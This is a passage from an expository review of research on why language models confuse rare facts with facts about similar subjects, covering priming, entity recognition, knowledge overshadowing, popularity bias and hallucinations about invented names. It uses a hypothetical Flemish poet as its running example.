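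Learning a rare fact may also disturb other facts, because an obscure person's details are often improbable words. Training on a sentence about Daems's birth could make "Aalst" a slightly more likely answer for other people's birthplaces. The update formula explains only part of this. Its answer term grows as the model's probability for the right answer falls, but it is nearly the same for a word with a chance of one in a thousand as for one with a chance of one in a hundred thousand. The less likely word does, however, need a larger total change before the model has learned it. In PaLM 2, priming rose along with memorisation over the first few training steps, but in Llama and Gemma it didn't, and Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

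They found two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word and made it less surprising. This cut priming by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and 50 per cent in the other two models. The result also suggests that surprise is a cause of priming and not just a sign of it, although the rewriting changed more than the word's probability.

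The other method was to discard the largest 8 per cent of the weight changes, whereas pruning usually discards the smallest. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96 per cent, and the model still remembered the text about as well. The model seems able to learn the new word without the changes that spread it most.

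## How conflation shows in a model's answers

To answer "Kortrijk" when asked where Lieve Daems was born, a model has to do at least three things: treat her name as familiar, retrieve an attribute for it, and answer instead of declining. Interference from Roelants or another similar subject could occur at any of these steps. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately and in different models, so the evidence is fragmented.

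### Recognising the name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions that mark whether a model recognises a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some directions that were active almost only on known subjects and others almost only on unknown ones. The best directions worked for all four kinds of subject and lay in the middle layers.

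These directions affect the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smaller chat model, it declined to answer almost every question about unfamiliar subjects and even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to make up a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The attention heads that carry attributes from the name to the answer also attended less to the name when the "unknown" direction was strong. Recognition therefore partly controls retrieval. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

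The misspelled name "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" direction, so resembling a famous name isn't always enough for a model to treat a name as known. But Daems resembles other poets in her attributes rather than in her name, and Ferrando and colleagues didn't test that kind of resemblance. They also discarded subjects for which the model got only some attributes right. Daems might well be such a subject for a model that gives the right language for her work but the wrong birthplace. If her similarity to other poets made the model treat her as known, it would go on to retrieve attributes that it never stored for her.

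Models also make errors about popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates two kinds of wrong answer in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. One kind occurs mainly with popular subjects, and the subject's internal vector is about as long as it is for correct answers, so a check based on familiarity would miss these errors. In the other kind, the vector is shorter.

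### Keeping subjects apart

A model that recognises a name must still identify which subject it refers to. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measured how well five models, the largest with 13 billion weights, separate mentions of different subjects. For each subject, the researchers collected the vectors of its mentions in many sentences and formed a cluster around their average. Purity is the share of the cluster that belongs to that subject, and inverse purity is the share of the subject's mentions that fall inside the cluster. The combined score is 1 when the cluster contains all of the subject's mentions and nothing else.

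The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 when one name could refer to several subjects, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one subject had several names. Most of the separation between subjects came from context. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by layer 8. Context would probably also help a model separate Lieve Daems from Jef Daems if the surrounding text made clear which of them it was about.

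These scores may overstate how well the models tell subjects apart, because Sakata and colleagues first reduced each vector to 20 dimensions with a method that looks for the directions that best separate the labelled subjects. A high score therefore means the information is present, but the model may not use it. When they inserted a mention's vector into a question with two candidate subjects, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model picked the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Better separation was only weakly correlated with better accuracy (0.18).

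They also dropped every subject with fewer than five mentions, because an average over so few vectors is unreliable. The people most at risk of conflation are therefore missing from the data, and a confusion between two people can show up only if both are included.

### When a common pattern displaces a rarer fact

A model can retrieve the wrong fact even when the question contains everything needed to identify the subject. When researchers asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un. This is knowledge overshadowing, an error in which frequent knowledge displaces rarer knowledge that shares part of its context. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to predict how often the error occurs.

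Their setup uses two groups of statements with some tokens in common. Each statement also has a token of its own, which here stands for the subject. All the statements in group A have one answer, and all those in group B have another. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared tokens with a token from group B but gives group A's answer. The error rate is

R = p(A's answer | shared tokens, B's token) / p(A's answer | shared tokens, A's token).

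Dividing by the second probability corrects for models that haven't learned group A either.

Three quantities raised this rate in models trained from scratch on random tokens. The relative popularity P is the number of statements in group A divided by the number in group B. The relative length L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it. In the North Korean example, L is 7, because "singer" is one token out of seven. The third quantity, S, is the size of the model. In each case, the rate grew with the logarithm:

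R = α log(P/P₀)

with different constants for L and S. The curves also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8 per cent.

The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights had an error rate of 79 per cent when group A was ten times as large as group B, and 100 per cent when it was a hundred times as large. The rates were lower on more natural questions, such as the dates of invented events, where the same model's error rate rose from 46 to 71 per cent over the same range.

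In these experiments, "popularity" means that many different statements share the same answer. Group A is large for this reason, and no single statement in it has to appear more often than those in group B. The equivalent for Daems would be a training text in which dozens of Flemish poets were born in Kortrijk and only she was born in Aalst. Overshadowing in this sense can affect a fact that isn't rare, as long as it is an exception among similar facts.

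### A stage that training can pass through

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked overshadowing during the training of four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In most settings, the error rate rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training and eventually fell to zero. As with frequent and rare facts, the models began to learn the exceptions only once the common pattern no longer dominated the loss.

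The matrix memory from the earlier sections goes through the same stage. Suppose each key is a sum of L equal, perpendicular parts, one for each token, and any two keys differ in one part. They then overlap by 1 − 1/L, which is 0.8 when L is 5. Now suppose P statements share the dominant answer, one exception has a different answer, and each statement appears equally often. In the plain sum, the exception's key gives its own answer a score of 1 and the dominant answer a score of 0.8P. With only five dominant statements, the wrong answer scores 4 and the correct one scores 1.

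Gradient descent corrects this eventually. Solving the same equations as for two facts, the exception returns the dominant answer until about

t = L ln(2P/(P + 1))

and the right one from then on, where t is again the number of exposures multiplied by the learning rate. With L = 5, the change comes at t = 2.6 when P is 5, and at t = 3.4 when P is 100. Recovery time grows in proportion to L, but P can't push it beyond 0.69L. If a network learns some exceptions faster than others, stopping it before it has learned them all would leave more errors where P and L are larger, which is the direction that Zhang and colleagues observed.

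The Pythia models recovered faster when P was larger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which a larger P means fewer exceptions for a fixed amount of training text. More training text made overshadowing start sooner but slowed recovery, because there were more exceptions to learn.

They also found that, during recovery, attention heads appeared that put more than a fifth of their attention on the one token, out of five, that identified the subject. When overshadowing worsened, some of these heads disappeared. In the network they examined most closely, the right answer overtook the dominant one at layer 5, where one such head passed its information to the feed-forward layer. They then removed connections from a fine-tuned model with 410 million weights, keeping mainly those that helped distinguish the two prompts. The model then correctly answered a question it had previously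 got wrong, but they give no success rate for this repair.

The matrix memory has no attention mechanism, and its key is given. In a transformer, a head that attends more to "Daems" and less to "Flemish poet" changes the key and reduces its overlap with the keys of other poets. Overshadowing may therefore depend as much on how the network forms its keys as on how it stores its facts.

### Subtracting the common pattern

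If the shared part of a question produces the wrong answer, then removing that part's contribution should help. Zhang and colleagues do this with a method called CoDA, which needs no further training. It hides different tokens in the question to find those the model is neglecting, then compares the model's predictions with and without them. The new score for an answer y is

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the neglected tokens hidden).

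Suppose the model gives Kortrijk a probability of 0.5 and Aalst 0.3. Hiding the name Daems leaves Kortrijk at 0.5 but lowers Aalst to 0.02. The name makes Aalst 15 times as likely and doesn't affect Kortrijk, so the method picks Aalst. To avoid absurd answers, it considers only those with at least 1 per cent of the top answer's probability. It can therefore recover a fact that the model has stored weakly, but not one that it never learned.

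The largest gains over ordinary decoding were 27.9 percentage points on a test of overshadowing that the researchers built, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap. These are the best results from either of two models with 7 billion weights, and the gain on another part of MemoTrap was only 5.5 points. Even with the largest gain, the model got just under half of the answers exactly right. NQ-Swap and MemoTrap also differ slightly from a test of overshadowing, because they measure whether a model follows a prompt that conflicts with what it learned in training.

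### What wrong answers have in common

Experiments with random tokens show what can happen, but not what models usually say when they get a real question wrong. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page on it. About 40 to 70 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers were more popular than the right one, depending on the type of question. Between 20 and 40 per cent appeared alongside the film, song or player in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did.

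The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of the wrong answers would have been more popular than the truth even if the model had picked them at random from the correct answers to other questions. For films, the typical wrong director was much less popular than the right one, with pages in 5 languages compared with 21. The clearest evidence comes from birthplaces, where the typical wrong city had pages in 186 languages and the typical right one in 75, and the model gave the same cities repeatedly.

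A model might name a large city for any player whose birthplace it doesn't know, whether or not a similar player was born there. This would be a preference for famous cities rather than conflation. The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found could produce this kind of error, because they depend little on the subject. To find conflation, researchers would have to check whether wrong answers are correct for people similar to the subject more often than for other people.

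A model may also confuse facts about a single subject, giving an answer that often appears alongside the subject instead of the correct one. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names a film's producer instead of its director. A model makes the same kind of mistake if it gives the town where Daems taught as her birthplace, which it can do without confusing her with another person.

All six models also gave wrong answers with high confidence, averaging 0.77 across the models. Adding a count of how often the subject and the answer appear together on Wikipedia made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones, raising the area under the curve from 0.84 to 0.88. The count could be less useful for obscure people, who appear in few articles.

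Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models favour popular answers by changing only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. When the wrong options were chosen without regard to popularity, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 65.1 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 62.8. When all three wrong options were more popular than the right one, accuracy fell to 58.7 and 55.4 per cent respectively. Small open models barely changed, and some improved slightly, perhaps because a famous but irrelevant name is easy to rule out. The researchers also report that 99.8 per cent of errors in one test went to a more popular option, but every wrong option in that test was more popular by design.

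### Questions about things that don't exist

The last step is deciding whether to answer at all. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with 62,411 invented names for terms, events and other things, so questions about them had no right answer. They made each name by recombining parts of real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner" and "levamisole dermatitis", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text. They counted a response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

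The rates varied widely between models of similar size. Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights, answered 73 per cent of the questions, while a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion answered 7 per cent. On average, the six models tested on the full set were wrong on 16 per cent of questions about whether a thing existed and 33 per cent of questions about what its name meant. Like the questions about meaning, "Where was Lieve Daems born?" takes for granted that its subject exists, so it may also prompt models to answer.

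Models treated invented names much as they treated rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, type of name and type of question, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare names and 0.32 with the rate for common names. The models that declined most often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones, so their success with invented names was partly due to general caution.

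The benchmark measures only whether a model declines, not where the made-up details come from. It would be well suited to tracing them, because the sources of every invented name are on record. If a model's account of an invented battle contained details of the real battles behind its name more often than details of other battles, that would be good evidence of leakage between similar names. But the similarity would be in the spelling, as with Peyton Ruth in the hand-built network.

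### Why size seems to help and to hurt

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. Yet in the recall law fitted by Smith and colleagues, larger models get obscure references right more often, and Hu and colleagues found less overlap between the keys of different facts in larger models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites work by Kandpal and colleagues on the BLOOM family of models, in which accuracy on rare facts grew steadily with the logarithm of model size. If overlap causes overshadowing, it is odd that overshadowing increases with model size while overlap decreases.

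Model size affects overshadowing less consistently than the law suggests. The 2024 paper gives separate results for five Pythia models, which share a design. The average error rate was 77 per cent for the smallest model (160 million weights), between 78 and 79 per cent for the next three, and 82 per cent for the largest (2.8 billion weights). But when group A was a hundred times as large as group B, the rate was higher for the smallest model (96 per cent) than for the largest (93 per cent). Increases are clearer between model families, such as Pythia and Llama, but these also differ in design and, in the fine-tuning tests, in what they had learned beforehand.

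The studies also measure different things. The recall law describes how many facts a model gets right after full pretraining, and Hu and colleagues measured overlap only between facts that every model already knew. The overshadowing experiments measure how often a model wrongly applies a pattern to an exception after training on a small, artificial data set, no larger than about 20 million tokens in the main pretraining experiments. A larger model could therefore know many more facts in total and still be more likely, at a certain point in training, to apply a pattern to its exceptions.

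Timing could explain much of the conflict. Huang and colleagues found that larger models showed overshadowing earlier and recovered sooner. If training stops early, a large model may be at its worst while a small one hasn't yet learned the pattern. If it stops later, the large model may have recovered while the small one is still making errors. Zhang and colleagues say they trained until the models converged. But when exceptions make up only about 1 per cent of the statements, the total loss could level off before a model has learned them.

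This explanation is plausible, but researchers would have to test it by training models of several sizes on the same facts and measuring the overlap between keys and the error rate throughout training. It also leaves open what happens in a full-sized model, where having more weights speeds up recovery but the much larger training text slows it down.

Whether a model declines to answer doesn't follow directly from how well it stores facts. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the Qwen 3 models mostly became better at declining as they grew from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, then worse at 32 billion. On questions about where an invented event or other named thing was located, their error rate fell from 33 to 16 per cent and then rose to 43.

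### Other explanations for errors on rare facts

A model could get Daems's birthplace wrong without any interference from similar people. It may never have learned the fact, it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it, or its training may have rewarded guessing.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the first two possibilities. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each one. If a model could complete the fact, or answer a question about it with that text in view, the fact counted as encoded. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the text, including two that asked for the subject instead of the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent unless they reasoned first. For these models,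 encoding was only a few percentage points worse for rarer facts than for popular ones, while recall was often more than 25 points worse.

The definitions could account for much of that contrast. A fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded, but all four to count as known. Suppose the tests are independent, and a model passes each one 95 per cent of the time for popular facts and 85 per cent of the time for rare ones. It would have encoded 99.8 per cent of the popular facts and 97.8 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 2 points. It would know 81 per cent of the popular facts and 52 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 29 points. The tests aren't independent, so the true effect of the definitions is probably smaller.

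Letting models reason before answering gives better evidence that they hold facts they fail to recall. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Some of these answers could be educated guesses, but Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess. "Never learned" is therefore a poor explanation for most of these errors in the strongest models they tested. It remains a good explanation for errors about someone like Daems, because facts that appear in only a handful of passages are far less well documented than facts from a Wikipedia page.

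He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, also found that recall depends on how the question is worded. They tested OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, on relations that work both ways, such as being someone's sibling. The models agreed more often that a famous person was the sibling of an obscure one than that the obscure person was the sibling of the famous one. When both people were famous, there was no significant difference. This is consistent with a fact being easier to recall when its subject is well known. But the right response was always "yes" or "true", so a model that agreed more readily when a sentence began with a famous name could show the same pattern.

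Failed retrieval may result from shared storage. The two-fact memory stores B's answer but returns A's because their keys overlap. Extra context or reasoning could add detail that separates the keys, so that the memory returns B's answer. Retrieval could also fail without any similar fact involved, because the question is worded differently from the training text.

For a third explanation, Jung and Gonen cite 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues, which links hallucination to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. If a correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1 in 800 chance of being right is worth making. The tenfold difference between Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 on invented names supports this kind of explanation, because it is hard to see how storage alone could cause it. But a reward for guessing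 explains only why the model names a town, not why that town is Kortrijk.

The explanations make different predictions about Daems:

| Explanation | Likely wrong answer | What should help | If the training text left out Roelants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | A town that is common in birthplace questions | More text about Daems | Little change |
| The question is a poor cue | Depends on the wording | Context like that in the training text | Little change |
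| Training rewards guessing | Any plausible town | A penalty for wrong answers | Little change |
| Similar facts share storage | A similar poet's town | Context that sets Daems apart | "Kortrijk" becomes less likely |

The most direct test, described in the last column, would train two copies of a model on the same text about Daems but include text about Roelants for only one of them. Several of the explanations may apply to the same error. A memory that never stored Daems's birthplace still returns the birthplace of the most similar poet. The same process can let a model correctly infer her language. A reward for guessing would make the model more likely to state that birthplace instead of declining to answer.

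### From small open models to current ones

The evidence about what happens inside models comes almost entirely from open ones with at most 13 billion weights. Ferrando and colleagues needed access to the activations, and Huang and colleagues had to train each model repeatedly under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues give a few examples from larger models. In one, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, attributed a paper with "scaling laws" in its title to the lead author of a better-known paper on the subject. These examples show that large models also make such errors, but they can't establish how often or what mechanism causes them.

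GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still found rare facts harder to recall, and popular wrong options still misled Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects and found that the effect of popularity depended on the model, so its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

Current models also often reason or search the web before they answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where recall was hardest, including on rare facts. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped chatbots decline questions about invented names, probably because the search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare names that appear in a few results. A search for Lieve Daems might find a page about Flemish poets that mentions both her and Roelants, and the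 model would have to avoid confusing the two women while reading it.
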